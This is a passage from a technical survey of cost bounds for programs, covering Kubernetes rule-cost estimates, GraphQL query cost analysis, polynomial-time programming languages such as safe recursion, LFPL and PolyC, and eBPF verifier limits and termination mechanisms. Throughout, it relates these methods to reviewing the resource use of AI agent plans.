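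In an example from the documentation, a rule requires every text in a list to contain the words "a string". With no limits on the list or the texts, Kubernetes rejects the rule because its estimated cost is more than 100 times the budget. If the author declares that the list has at most 25 items and each text at most 10 characters, the server accepts the same rule, since it then has to search at most 250 characters. Moving the rule from the list to the individual items doesn't change the estimate, because the server multiplies the cost of one evaluation by the 25 times it may run.

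A rule that every number in a list equals 5 passes without any declared limit, but the same rule on a list of lists fails because the estimate multiplies the largest possible number of lists by the largest possible length of each. This is pessimistic, since one request could hardly contain that many lists of that length.

In a published version of its source code, Kubernetes limits the estimate to 10 million units for one rule and 100 million for all the rules in a definition. According to Google (2023), a rule usually exceeds its limit only if it does at least n² work on something of unlimited size. So the check mostly catches rules whose authors forgot to declare a size limit, and adding one normally fixes them. The people affected don't always realize this. Red Hat recorded a case where one of its own products failed to install because the estimate for a rule was over a hundred times the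 limit.

Kubernetes also caps evaluation at run time. It stops a single evaluation at 1 million units, roughly a tenth of a second according to comments in the code. The cap for all the rules on one object is 10 million units, or about a second. Debian's *config.go*, a packaged copy of the code from a later release, has the same 10 million figure. On these numbers, a rule that might use 5 million units in one evaluation would pass the estimate but could still be stopped at run time. The estimate makes an interrupted evaluation unlikely but doesn't rule it out, so it is weaker than a cost bound.

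### Queries in GraphQL

GraphQL is a language for requesting data from an online service. A client can ask for nested data, such as a user's projects, the open issues in each project and the labels on each issue, and receive it all in one response. A query of a few lines can request a vast amount of data. Cha, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis*, cite an earlier survey in which over 80% of commercial or large open-source services had designs that allowed responses of exponential size. They also read the documentation of 30 public services and found that 25 described no analysis of query cost.

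Their own method computes two figures from the text of a query. One is the number of objects in the response, and the other is the number of function calls that the server makes to collect them. Both use the same kind of multiplication. If a query requests a list of at most l items, the price of an item is w, and the inner part of the query costs q for each item, then

objects ≤ l × (w + q).

For calls, the formula is w + l × q, where w is now the cost of a call, because the server fetches the whole list with one call but may need more calls for each item in it. Cha and colleagues proved that the results are never too low. The proof assumes that the service respects any maximum list length stated in a query, and that a list with no stated maximum is no longer than a default the operator has entered in a settings file.

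They tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated queries, half to the code-hosting site GitHub and half to the review site Yelp. No estimate was too low. The table shows how often the estimates were exact or nearly so. Each column includes the queries in the column before it.

| Figure estimated | Exact | Less than 25% too high | Less than 50% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, calls | 54.7% | 84.9% | 92.2% |
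| GitHub, objects | 8.4% | 60.3% | 84.0% |
| Yelp, calls | 60.1% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| Yelp, objects | 21.8% | 26.1% | 30.1% |

Cha and colleagues conclude that the bounds are tight enough for practical use. That seems fair for GitHub, where the median estimate of response size was 19% too high, but it is generous for Yelp, where about 70% of the estimates were at least 50% too high. Most of the error comes from queries that request more data than exists. For example, a query may request ten reviews of a restaurant that has three, and analyzing the query's text can't reveal the shortfall. The test also left out queries with an estimated cost above 1,000, to limit the load on the two services, and the bounds were loosest for the larger queries.

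Three open-source tools did much worse on the GitHub queries. One couldn't read the maximum list lengths stated in queries, so it had to be tested with an assumed length of 100 items for each of those lists, and the tool's median estimate was 634% too high. The other two counted a list without a stated maximum as a single item, and about 64% of their estimates were too low. GitHub's own check had a similar fault. When Cha and colleagues sent a query with an exponentially large response, the check accepted it, and the server processed it until timing out. GitHub has since corrected the check.

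The current rules are in GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API*. Every query has to state a maximum between 1 and 100 for each paged list, and it may not request more than 500,000 objects in total. One of the documentation's examples requests 100 projects, 50 issues for each project and 60 labels for each issue. Its cost works out as follows:

| List | Requests | Objects |
|---|---|---|
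| Projects | 1 | 100 |
| Issues | 100 | 5,000 |
| Labels | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 5,101 | 305,100 |

The query is within the limit. If it requested 100 labels for each issue instead of 60, the total would be 505,100 objects, and GitHub would reject the query before fetching anything. GitHub also divides the number of requests by 100 to calculate how many points the query uses, which is 51 here. Most users have 5,000 points an hour, enough to run it 98 times. Like Kubernetes, GitHub backs up its estimate with a limit at run time, cutting off any request that takes longer than ten seconds.

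Shopify, which hosts online shops, estimates the cost of each query to its main GraphQL service before running it, and refuses any query estimated above 1,000 points. An object adds 1 point to the estimate by default, and an operation that changes data adds 10. The app sending the query must have enough points to cover the full estimate before the query starts, and it gets back any points the query doesn't use. An estimate that is too high therefore delays the app, but the app loses no extra points in the end.

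### A size for every list and a price for every step

All of these methods need a maximum size for every collection the program goes through and a cost for every basic operation, and the program's text may not contain this information. If one list has no maximum size, the bound is infinite or close to it, even if the analysis handles everything else carefully. The amortized bound for joining lists is a formula in their lengths, so calculating a number from it requires knowing those lengths.

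Each step's result also needs a maximum size, because it is often the input to the next step. Assigning each instruction a fixed amount of work would miss the danger in the Bitcoin script that keeps doubling the size of a value.

A mistake in either kind of information makes the bound wrong. Red Hat describes a fault in which Kubernetes ignored the declared maximum length of certain texts, so the server's estimates for harmless rules were far too high. A wrong cost for an operation can also make the estimate too low. Kubernetes allows some rules to check whether a user has permission to do something, and its developers deliberately set a high cost of about 350,000 units for each check. A policy with a budget of 10 million units should therefore run out after 28 checks. One developer reported on GitHub that a test with 29 checks didn't reach the limit, and suspected the code that sets the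 costs. Errors like this may go unnoticed for a long time, because users are less likely to report an estimate that is too low than one that is too high.

The guarantee also depends on something enforcing the maximum sizes. Kubernetes rejects any object that exceeds its declared limits, so no object is larger than the estimate assumed by the time a rule runs. The GraphQL analysis has to assume that the service respects its stated maximums. While testing the analysis, Cha and colleagues found that Yelp ignored the maximum for two kinds of review list, which Yelp's engineers confirmed was a bug. Until they fixed it, a query for ten reviews could return more, and the proof that the estimate was safe did not apply.

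The plan "Summarise the inbox" doesn't limit the number of model calls. Writing a limit into the plan fixes this. "Summarise the newest 200 messages" makes at most 200 model calls, whatever the inbox contains, provided that the loop stops at 200. If each call costs at most four cents, the plan costs at most $8.

### Asking a language model for the bound

A reviewer could also ask a language model how much time and memory a plan will use. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to this by asking models to predict how a program's time and memory use grow with its input, and to write programs that meet a stated growth rate. The reasoning models in the test were the best at writing correct code but didn't have the same lead in understanding its complexity. Those models are well over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

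Even a better model's predicted growth rate would not be a cost bound. A growth rate such as n² leaves out the constant factors, and a model that is right about 99 plans in 100 is still wrong about one. A model can be more useful if it produces a bound along with evidence for it, because evidence is often much easier to check than to find.

A model can propose the credits for an amortized analysis, and a short program can check them. In append(append(xs, ys), zs), each element of xs needs one credit for the inner call and one for the outer call, while each element of ys needs one for the outer call. If the model proposes only one credit for each element of xs, the checker tests whether 1 ≥ 1 + 1 and rejects the proposal. If it proposes two for each element of xs and one for each element of ys, the checker accepts. The reviewer has to trust the checker and the price list, but not the source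 of the credits.

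## Can a language admit only programs that run in polynomial time?

A cost analysis looks for a bound on a finished program, and for some harmless programs it finds none. Language designers can instead choose rules under which nobody can write an exponential-time program. This field is called implicit computational complexity, "implicit" because the programs need no step counter or time limit. Its usual target is polynomial time, where the running time is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. Such a language excludes the ten-line tower program. It also excludes the program that reads a number n and repeats one step n times, because each extra binary digit in n doubles the work.

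Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately suggested in 1965 that the computations people can carry out in practice are those that take polynomial time. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) review the reasons for this view in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*. Addition, multiplication and other familiar operations have polynomial-time methods. The same problems can be solved in polynomial time on any reasonable model of a computer. If one polynomial-time program passes its result to another, the two together still take polynomial time.

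### Recursion with a length limit

Cobham also described the polynomial-time functions without mentioning a machine. He started from recursion, as in the primitive recursive functions, but made it work through the digits of a number. Ordinary primitive recursion counts down from y to 0, which takes around a billion billion steps if y has 60 binary digits. Cobham's version removes one digit at a time, so it takes 60 steps.

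Heraud and Nowak (2011), in *A Formalization of Polytime Functions*, state the scheme for strings of binary digits. Write ε for the empty string, and y0 or y1 for the string y with a digit added at the end. A new function f comes from three functions g, h₀ and h₁ that we already have:

f(ε, x) = g(x)

f(y0, x) = h₀(y, f(y, x), x)

f(y1, x) = h₁(y, f(y, x), x)

This still allows exponential growth. Suppose double(s) returns a string twice as long as s. We can define e(ε) as the string 1, and both e(y0) and e(y1) as double(e(y)). A 60-digit input then causes 60 doublings, so the output has 2⁶⁰ digits.

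Cobham therefore required whoever defines f to also name a function j, already in the class, such that f(y, x) is never longer than j(y, x). To allow long enough bounds, the class includes a starting function called smash, which turns inputs of lengths a and b into an output of length a × b + 1. Combinations of smash can bound any polynomial in the length of the inputs, but no function in the class has outputs whose length grows faster than a polynomial. The class excludes e because no j is long enough to bound it. The class contains exactly the functions that a program can compute in polynomial time.

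Somebody has to prove the length condition, because it depends on the values f takes, which a checker can't simply read off the definition. Heraud and Nowak point out that this rules out an automatic test for membership. A reviewer would need a bound on the size of the results before the language could guarantee anything about time.

### Safe recursion

In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook found rules that make the proof unnecessary. They divide the arguments of each function into normal ones and safe ones, and write a semicolon between them, as in f(x; y). A function can recurse only on a normal argument. It can do simple things with a safe argument, such as adding a digit, removing a digit, testing the last digit, or passing it on to another function as a safe argument. Their recursion scheme is:

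f(ε, x; y) = g(x; y)

f(z0, x; y) = h₀(z, x; f(z, x; y), y)

f(z1, x; y) = h₁(z, x; f(z, x; y), y)

The recursive call f(z, x; y) appears to the right of the semicolon in h₀ and h₁, so its result is safe. A separate composition rule prevents expressions in normal positions from using safe variables. Values can therefore move from normal to safe positions but not back, as *Cyclic Implicit Complexity* (2021) explains. Inside a recursion, the result so far can never set the number of passes of another recursion, which rules out line 6 of the tower program, `LOOP X`. *Non-uniform complexity via non-wellfounded proofs* (2022) calls this a "seemingly modest constraint", but it keeps every program within polynomial time.

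Multiplication shows what the rules allow. To keep the example short, let a string's length stand for a number, so that any string of three digits means 3. Here i is either digit:

plus(ε; y) = y

plus(zi; y) = plus(z; y) with one digit added

mult(ε, x;) = ε

mult(zi, x;) = plus(x; mult(z, x;))

The last line puts x, which is normal, in the normal position of plus and the recursive result in the safe position, both of which are allowed. For 3 times 4, the program starts from the empty string and adds four digits three times.

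Now try to compute powers of two by adding the previous result to itself:

power(ε;) = 1

power(zi;) = plus(power(z;); power(z;))

The function plus recurses on its first argument, so that argument must be normal. The recursive result is safe, so a checker rejects the definition for passing it there. Repeated multiplication fails for the same reason, since both arguments of mult are normal. The checker can find these errors from the positions of the semicolons alone, without working out what any function computes.

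The rules work because they keep the output of any function no longer than its longest safe argument plus some polynomial in the lengths of its normal arguments. If each pass adds at most q digits, then A passes add at most A × q. Without the rules, a pass could double the result's length. *On Quasi-Interpretations, Blind Abstractions and Implicit Complexity* builds the polynomial from the program's text. For a recursion over an argument of length A, it adds the number of digits h₀ can add to the number h₁ can add, multiplies the sum by A, and then adds the digits from g. For the function plus, this gives 2A, twice the true figure, because the formula counts both branches although each pass takes only one.

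A small change to the rules can remove the polynomial-time guarantee. *A new function algebra of EXPTIME functions by safe nested recursion* keeps the division into normal and safe arguments but allows a form of nested recursion, and the resulting language computes exactly the exponential-time functions. A reviewer therefore needs to know which version of "safe recursion" a plan language uses before concluding that its programs run in polynomial time.

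### One token for each list cell

Safe recursion rejects some ordinary programs, including insertion sort. Insertion sort takes off the first element of a list, sorts the rest, and inserts the element where it belongs. The insertion must recurse on the sorted rest, but that list is the result of a recursive call, so it is a safe value, and safe recursion forbids recursing on safe values. Yet insertion sort needs at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to sort n elements.

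Martin Hofmann's language LFPL, from 1999, accepts insertion sort. It lets a program recurse on the result of another recursion but prevents that result from growing. Every cell of a list contains one token, which Hofmann wrote as a diamond. Building a cell uses up a token, and taking a cell apart gives it back. A program can't create tokens, and it can't copy them, because it may use a variable only once if the variable's type contains tokens. The lists in a program therefore never have more cells in total than the lists it received.

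The doubling function shows the tokens at work. If each unit of a number takes one token, the definition is:

double(0) = 0

double(n + 1) = double(n) + 2

Taking one unit off the input releases one token, but adding two units to the output requires two tokens. The type checker finds no token for the second unit and rejects the function. This also blocks the exponential function, whose natural definition doubles its previous result.

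Reversing a list needs no extra tokens. The program takes each element off the front of the old list and puts it on the front of the new one, reusing its token:

| Old list | New list | Tokens in the old list | Tokens in the new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | empty | 3 | 0 |
| b, c | a | 2 | 1 |
| c | b, a | 1 | 2 |
| empty | c, b, a | 0 | 3 |

Insertion sort works similarly. The element to insert comes with the token from its old cell. As the program moves along the sorted list, it takes each cell apart and rebuilds it with the same token. It uses the spare token to build a cell for the new element.

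LFPL also requires the body of a recursion to use only what it is given on each pass. The body appears once in the text but may run many times, so if it could use a token from outside, that one token might end up in several cells.

*LFPL* (Glover and Hoffmann, 2026) gives the first complete account of the language, with proofs checked by computer. If a program receives n tokens, no recursion over a list can make more than n passes. The program's text fixes how deeply recursions nest, so the running time is at most a polynomial in n. The paper also shows how easily a new feature can break this bound. If programs could copy functions freely, a common extension in related languages, a program could turn a function f into one that applies f twice, then one that applies it four times, and so on. A list of 30 cells would lead to about a billion calls, although no list ever grows.

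Their other main result is that LFPL can compute every polynomial-time function whose output is no longer than its input. If the output can be a stack instead of a list, LFPL can compute all polynomial-time functions. This is surprising because a program with n tokens may need to store n² items or more. The program can do this by storing data inside functions, which need tokens only while the program is reading or changing the data and return them afterwards.

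While preparing the proof, Glover and Hoffmann found errors in Hofmann's 2002 proof. For very short inputs, his storage device could have no room. The errors were repairable, but they had remained uncorrected for more than twenty years.

### Copying rules and tiers

Other designs restrict copying more generally. In linear logic, a proof can serve as a program, and it must use each assumption exactly once unless a special mark permits copying. Light linear logic and soft linear logic weaken what the mark permits so that copies can't keep producing more copies, and the nesting depth of the marks determines the exponent of the polynomial. Tier-based type systems stay closer to everyday programming. They assign each variable of an ordinary loop program to a tier, and prevent data that grows inside a loop from flowing into the variables that control loops. This is again the division into normal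 and safe. Some of these systems also accept programs that never stop, so they need a separate proof of termination.

*A Programming Language for Feasible Solutions* (Chen, Fu and Long, 2025) introduces PolyC, which closely resembles C so that programmers will find it familiar. PolyC programs always terminate, and they compute exactly the polynomial-time functions. The language has two types of whole number, ordinary and iterable. A loop such as `for (i < size(z))` makes one pass for each binary digit of z, and z must be iterable. No iterable variable can change inside a loop. PolyC has no built-in multiplication, because a loop that repeatedly squares a number would double the number's length on every pass.

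### Every function, but not every program

The theorems about these languages prove that for every polynomial-time function, the language has some program that computes it. The language still rejects some programs that run in polynomial time.

The usual proof is to take a machine that computes the function and simulate it one step at a time. In PolyC, two numbers represent the machine's tape, and a loop runs for d × nᵈ passes, where d is large enough to cover the machine's running time. The result does not look like a program people would normally write. The programmer also has to know a suitable d in advance, so the proof doesn't help if they have no idea how long the computation takes.

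The checker can also reject programs that people actually write over details. Chen and colleagues give two versions of the standard method for multiplying x by y, which take about the same time. The checker rejects the version that loops over the digits of y while changing y in the loop. It accepts the version that first copies y into an iterable variable z and loops over the digits of z.

To total an invoice, a plan has to add up price × quantity for each line, but a related rule in PolyC forbids multiplying two ordinary numbers inside a loop. The author can fix this by giving the multiplication an extra iterable argument with at least as many digits as any quantity on the invoice. This is a nuisance, but it makes the author state how large the quantities can be.

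Restricting a language to polynomial time can exclude a function itself, not just some of the programs that compute it. One example is the function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, where the sequence starts 1, 1 and each later number is the sum of the previous two. The thousandth has about 700 binary digits, and any computer can find it instantly. But the input 1,000 has only ten binary digits, and each digit added to the input roughly doubles the length of the output. Ladha and colleagues point out that just writing the answer down therefore takes time exponential in the length of the input. A language restricted to polynomial time can compute this function only if the caller supplies n in a longer form, such as a string of n ones. PolyC's example program for packing a knapsack takes its weight limit in this form.

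Any checker that always gives an answer and never accepts an exponential-time program must reject some polynomial-time programs. The proof builds the halting problem into a program, much as in the proof of Meyer and Ritchie's Theorem 6. The program simulates n steps of M, where n is the length of its input, and runs for another 2ⁿ steps if M has stopped by then. It runs in polynomial time exactly when M never stops, so a checker that accepted exactly the polynomial-time programs would decide whether M stops. A polynomial-time language also can't express its own interpreter, for the same kind of reason that a total language can't. Chen and colleagues note that interpreting all programs in such a language always takes more than polynomial time.

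The checker would often reject plans written by a language model, at least at first. The model's training data contains far more Python than PolyC, and the algorithms it has learned are the natural ones. If the checker reports which rule the plan broke, the model can try again. A change like copying y into z should be easy, but restructuring a sort to satisfy safe recursion is harder.

The rewritten plan may also be slower. One of Chen and colleagues' examples tests whether a path connects two points in a network, using a table with one entry for each pair of points. Two nested loops each run over the whole table, although the program leaves the outer loop early if no points are left to explore. For 100 points the table has 10,000 entries, so the loops allow up to 100 million passes. The usual search reads each entry at most once.

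### Is "polynomial" a bound?

A reviewer who knows only that a plan runs in polynomial time does not know the exponent or the constant. If the plan takes n⁷ steps and the input has length 1,000, it needs 10²¹ steps, which would take about 32,000 years at a billion steps a second. Meyer and Ritchie, after dismissing their own enormous bounds as useless in practice, remarked that x⁷ and even 10⁷ times x are open to the same objection. When x is 1,000, 10⁷ times x steps take only ten seconds of processor time at that speed, but they would be far too slow if each step were a call to a model.

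Ladha and colleagues answer that high exponents hardly ever matter. For every k there are problems that no program can solve in fewer than about nᵏ steps, but mathematicians construct them to be that hard. Most problems that people care about have low exponents. For linear programming, the task of finding the best solution within a set of linear limits, successive algorithms lowered the exponent from 4 to about 2.4.

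This is a good defence of polynomial time as a way to classify problems, but a reviewer has to approve a particular program, and these languages let an agent write a very slow program for an easy problem. Polynomial time can also be too strict. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on its worst inputs, yet people have used it successfully for decades.

PolyC shows how slow an accepted program can be. In this fragment, z is iterable and o is ordinary:

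```
o = 1;
for (i < size(z))
  for (j < size(z))
    o = o + o;
z = o;
```

If z has n digits at the start, o doubles n² times, so z ends with n² + 1 digits. The last line can change z because it is outside the loops. Now set z to 2, which has two binary digits, and write the fragment six times in a row:

| Copy | Digits of z before | Passes of the inner loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 |
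| 3 | 26 | 676 |
| 4 | 677 | 458,329 |
| 5 | 458,330 | about 210 billion |
| 6 | about 210 billion | about 4 × 10²² |

At a billion passes a second, the fifth copy takes three and a half minutes and the sixth takes 1.4 million years. The program has about thirty lines and nests its loops only two deep. It has no input, so in complexity theory its running time is a constant.

In line with this pattern, Chen and colleagues prove that if loops nest at most d deep and k of them follow one another, the running time grows no faster than n to the power dᵏ. Six pairs of nested loops give n⁶⁴. As a program gets longer, the exponent can grow exponentially and the running time doubly exponentially. The reviewer is much better off than with LOOP, where the same number of lines can build a tower of exponents, but still can't assume that a short plan will run quickly.

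### Systems that produce the polynomial

Some of these systems can give the reviewer a formula that bounds a program's running time. Heraud and Nowak derived an explicit polynomial bound for programs in Bellantoni and Cook's language, whereas the original proof needed only to show that such a bound exists. They did this for cryptography, where a security proof has to limit an attacker's computing power.

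For LFPL, Glover and Hoffmann build the polynomial piece by piece from the program's text. They assign each kind of operation a number of units and count a recursion as n times its body, where n is the number of tokens. If a function call and a recursion step count as one unit each and everything else as zero, reversing a list of n elements takes at most 2n + 4 units, or 2,004 for 1,000 elements. For insertion sort, the same method counts n insertion steps for each of n elements, or a million for a list of 1,000. This is about twice the true worst case of 499,500 comparisons, which is still close enough for most decisions.

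These figures come from adding up resource use over the structure of a program, much as the analyses in the previous section do. Amortized resource analysis grew out of LFPL, with credits in place of tokens. The language's rules ensure that the total is always a polynomial, but somebody still has to calculate it for the reviewer. PolyC's published limit gives the rate of growth but not the constant.

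Another explicit polynomial comes from *(Implicitly) Characterizing Probabilistic Polynomial Time as Used in Cryptography* (Dal Lago and Giusti, 2026). Cryptographers call an attack efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of the key. An attack can make random choices and call an outside function, such as one that encrypts messages with a secret key. Dal Lago and Giusti prove that a small language called λBLL computes exactly the functions that are efficient in this sense, both with and without an outside function to call.

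A program's types in λBLL contain much of the information a reviewer would want. Every string's length is declared as a polynomial in the key length i. The type of an attack also includes a polynomial that limits its calls to the outside function. If that polynomial is 2i and the key has 128 digits, the attack can make at most 256 calls. Another polynomial, calculated from the types, limits the total number of steps.

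### When a tool returns more than the plan received

All these guarantees measure running time against the length of the input, and assume that the program has its whole input at the start. An agent plan gets much of its data later, from tools. A search request of thirty characters might return forty messages or forty thousand, and no polynomial in the length of the request bounds the size of the result for every possible mailbox.

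The rules of these languages exclude some ordinary operations. PolyC can accept a new built-in operation only if its result exceeds the data already stored by at most a polynomial in the lengths of the iterable variables. Joining two ordinary strings breaks this rule, since a loop could then double a string on every pass, as in the email thread where each reply quotes everything before it. A mailbox search breaks the rule too. In LFPL, a list of 40,000 messages needs 40,000 tokens, but a plan that starts with a short request doesn't have that many.

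A designer could let a tool supply new tokens along with its results, but the checker would then accept some plans whose data grows exponentially, because every line written in the language would still follow the rules. Suppose a tool takes a list of messages and returns all the replies to them, and each message has two replies. This tool does the same thing as the forbidden doubling function. A plan that starts with one message and calls the tool thirty times, each time on the previous result, ends up with about a billion messages.

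λBLL avoids the problem by giving the replies of an outside function a declared length, just like any other string. A plan language could do the same for tools, provided that the system running the plan enforces the limit. The reviewer can then count the declared sizes as part of the input. If a search returns at most 200 messages, the LFPL method allows 40,000 insertion steps for sorting them, and with 40,000 messages it would allow 1.6 billion. The count of steps still treats each outside call as a single unit, whatever that call really costs.

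## How do instruction limits work, and why did Linux need more than a proof of termination?

Counting an outside call as one step, however long it takes, has already caused trouble in Linux. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can load small programs while it is running, through a mechanism called eBPF (often just BPF). Companies use these programs to filter network traffic, enforce security rules and monitor their machines. Before a program runs, a checker called the verifier has to confirm that it will stop, and it rejects the program if confirming this would take examining more than a million instructions. This check doesn't limit how long a program can run, and some programs that pass it could run for millions of years.

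### Four limits that people confuse

An "instruction limit" can apply to the instructions in a program's text, those that a checker examines, or those that the processor executes. A time limit often serves the same purpose. The four can be very different for the same plan:

```
for each of the newest 1,000 messages
  if the message is long
    shorten it
  file it
```

| What the limit counts | Amount for this plan | When the limit applies |
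|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 4 lines | before the run |
| Lines examined | about 3,000, or vastly more | during the check |
| Lines executed inside the loop | 2,000 to 3,000 | during the run |
| Elapsed time | depends on how long filing takes | during the run |

The number of lines examined varies so much because message lengths aren't known during checking, so the checker has to consider both a long and a short message each time. If it follows every combination separately, the number of paths doubles with each message and passes a million at the twentieth. A better checker detects that the plan is in the same situation after filing a message, whether or not the plan shortened it first. It continues from that point only once, so it needs to examine only about 3,000 lines.

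A checker can also examine far fewer lines than the processor will execute if it can analyze a whole loop at once. A limit on the lines examined then does very little to limit the number executed.

### What the verifier's million counts

The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and skips a stretch when it has already checked an equivalent case. According to *Did you know?* (2023), an explainer on eBPF's size limits, the first version allowed programs of up to 4,096 instructions and let the verifier process up to 32,768 instructions while checking one. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* still gives 4,096 as the maximum program length for users without special privileges, but the verifier can now process up to a million instructions.

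The limit of one million instructions protects the kernel from slow checks and is based on the verifier's speed. Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, explained that the verifier could now examine that many instructions in a tenth of a second on a typical machine. Before he made it faster, a specially written program could take several seconds to check.

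Small changes to a program can greatly change this count. In *BPF verifier complexity limit*, viveksb007 (2026) compiled the same source code twice, once with a function merged into the code that calls it and once with the function kept separate. The merged version had 38 instructions, and the verifier rejected it after examining 1,000,001. The separate version had 43 instructions, and the verifier accepted it after examining 6,742.

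The limit also creates work for people whose programs are harmless. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, collected 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 of them, the developers had split up or simplified a program that was too large or complex for the verifier's limits. One system for speeding up a data cache needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to split them into seven.

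If a program makes no outside calls, the limit on the check does keep its run short. In *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Sahu (2024) tested a program that reached the limit by adding to a counter about 100,000 times, and it ran for about 0.7 milliseconds.

### How helper functions escape the limit

Most useful eBPF programs call helper functions, which are ordinary parts of the kernel that look up data, send messages or take locks. The verifier checks that the program calls a helper correctly, but doesn't examine the helper's own code. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, counted 249 helpers in one version of Linux. More than a third of them could call 500 or more other kernel functions. A single instruction in the verifier's count can therefore start a great deal of work.

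Some helpers repeat part of the eBPF program a given number of times. The verifier doesn't check each repetition separately, so a million repetitions need not take longer to verify than ten. When these loops are nested, their repetition counts multiply, as in a LOOP program. Three nested loops of a million repetitions each run the innermost code 10¹⁸ times, which would take about 32 years at a billion repetitions a second.

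Jia, Sahu and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They wrote a program with nested calls to a loop helper, which the verifier accepted, and let it run for 800 seconds, long enough for the kernel to report that a processor was stuck. They calculated that a version with more nesting could run for millions of years. The verifier's conclusion that the program would stop was still correct, because every loop had a fixed number of passes.

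A long run does more damage in the kernel than in an ordinary application. Linux normally shares a processor by pausing one task to let another run. But in the kernel's standard configuration it can't pause an eBPF program, so other tasks that need that processor have to wait until the program ends. In one of Sahu's tests, attaching a long-running program to a system call (a request from an application to the kernel) reduced the number of calls completed per second to zero. Uninstalling the program didn't help, because that only prevents new runs. The operator could either wait for the current run to finish or restart the machine.

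Usually only administrators can now load eBPF programs, so the main danger is a mistake rather than an attack. A reviewer of an agent plan also worries mainly about mistakes.

### Estimating the running time in advance

Sahu's first remedy was to estimate a program's running time before the kernel accepts it. His estimator resembles the tools that Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed. It measures the shortest and longest times each helper takes, then uses the verifier's exploration of the program to add these times along every path. For a loop helper, it multiplies the time for one pass by the number of passes. The result is a range from the shortest possible running time to the longest.

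He tested it on 13 sample programs from the Linux source code, and every measured time fell within the predicted range. The top of the range was between 1.3 and 46 times the measured time, with a median of 4.3. These three programs had the lowest, median and highest ratios:

| Program | Predicted range (nanoseconds) | Measured time (nanoseconds) | Top of range ÷ measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| trace event | 171 to 7,878 | 6,252 | 1.3 |
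| test current task under cgroup | 315 to 3,224 | 753 | 4.3 |
| tracex2 | 48 to 4,028 | 88 | 46 |

Sahu himself calls the estimates too broad. How much this matters depends on where the program runs. An extra four microseconds hardly matters in a monitoring tool that runs once a second, but could matter a lot in a program that handles every network packet.

The estimator was more impressive on a program that picked a random number from about four billion possibilities and, in only eleven cases, ran two nested loops with a million passes in total. Ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed those cases. The estimator gave a worst case of 180 milliseconds, and the slow case took 125 milliseconds when Sahu ran it.

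However, a program could run for longer than the top of the range, because the helper times come from measurement. Some helpers took hundreds or thousands of times longer when several processors tried to take the same lock. Sahu also left out some rare results that were 100 to 400 times the slowest remaining time, which he suspected came from unrelated interruptions. The estimator also can't give a useful upper figure when a program receives the number of passes only during the run, just as nobody can limit the work in "summarise the inbox" without a maximum number of messages.

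### Stopping a program that holds a lock

The second remedy was a way to stop programs that had already started. This is difficult because an eBPF program shares the kernel's resources. It might lock some data so that nothing else can change it, search the data, and then release the lock. If the kernel ended the program during the search, the lock would stay in place, and every other task that needed the data would wait forever. Memory and other resources can also be lost if a program ends before releasing them.

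Sahu's solution uses something that the verifier has already proved, which is that every path through the program releases whatever the program holds. When the kernel loads a program, it also prepares a second copy for emergencies. In this copy, empty functions replace all the helpers except those that release something, and loops end as soon as possible. To stop a run, the kernel moves it to the same place in the emergency copy:

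| Original program | Emergency copy |
|---|---|
| take the lock | do nothing |
| search the data | do nothing |
| release the lock | release the lock |

If the program already holds the lock when it is told to stop, it skips any remaining work and releases the lock. If a helper is running at that point, the kernel has to let it finish, because interrupting it could leave the kernel's data inconsistent.

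From his measurements, Sahu estimated that stopping takes between 1.2 and 1.9 milliseconds, and a complete test took 1.6. The mechanism had no noticeable effect on the speed of normal runs, but loading a program took longer because the verifier had to check extra versions of it. Releasing the lock doesn't undo changes the program has already made. Sahu notes that an early stop can leave data in an inconsistent state, and suggests that future work make each run take effect completely or not at all. Stopping an agent's plan early can also leave work half-finished.

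In April 2025 Sahu sent the design to the kernel's developers as *Fast-Path approach for BPF program Termination*. He wrote that the verifier ensures that programs terminate but that "the total execution time of BPF programs is not bounded".

Another developer replied that the proposal mixed two questions, how the kernel decides to stop a program and how it cleans up afterwards. The developer also doubted that rushing to the end would always be quick. One eBPF program can start another, and each program in a chain of 32 could use the full time limit, making the total 32 times as long. A function that the emergency copy still calls might also have a different eBPF program attached to it, which could get stuck too. The developer argued that a method that stops the program at once and returns control to the kernel would be easier to reason about.

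A method of that kind needs a record of what the program holds. Juntong Deng had posted an early version of such a record in February 2025, which Alden (2025) described in *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* on the Linux news site LWN. The kernel keeps a small table during each run, adding an entry when the program acquires a resource and removing it when the program releases that resource. If the kernel has to stop the program, the table lists what it must release. Keeping the table adds a little work to every run, including the vast majority that the kernel never needs to stop. Deng's patches implemented the table but not the code that would stop a program.

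### Loops that end themselves, and watchdog timers

The kernel already has a gentler way to end some long loops. The Linux kernel's *bpf: Introduce may_goto instruction* added an instruction that programmers can place in a loop. It normally does nothing, but the kernel can use it to break out of the loop. The program then continues after the loop, so it still reaches the code that releases its locks. The programmer has to allow for the loop ending early, perhaps with only some items processed.

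At first, a hidden counter ended such a loop after about 8 million passes. The number of passes is a poor guide to time, because a pass might add two numbers or search a large table. *bpf: Add verifier support for timed may_goto* later replaced this limit with a time limit of about a quarter of a second. Reading the clock on every pass would slow the loop, so the program counts passes and checks the clock only occasionally. The time limit applies only to loops that contain `may_goto`, and a program can still spend a long time in a single call.

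Rex, a system built by Jia, Qin and colleagues, does without the verifier and limits the running time of the whole program. Programmers write in a restricted form of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. To handle termination, Rex uses a watchdog timer, which regularly interrupts the processor to check whether a program has run for too long. If it has, Rex goes through a list of the resources the program holds, releases them and removes the program from the kernel. Like Sahu's mechanism, Rex waits for any running helper to finish.

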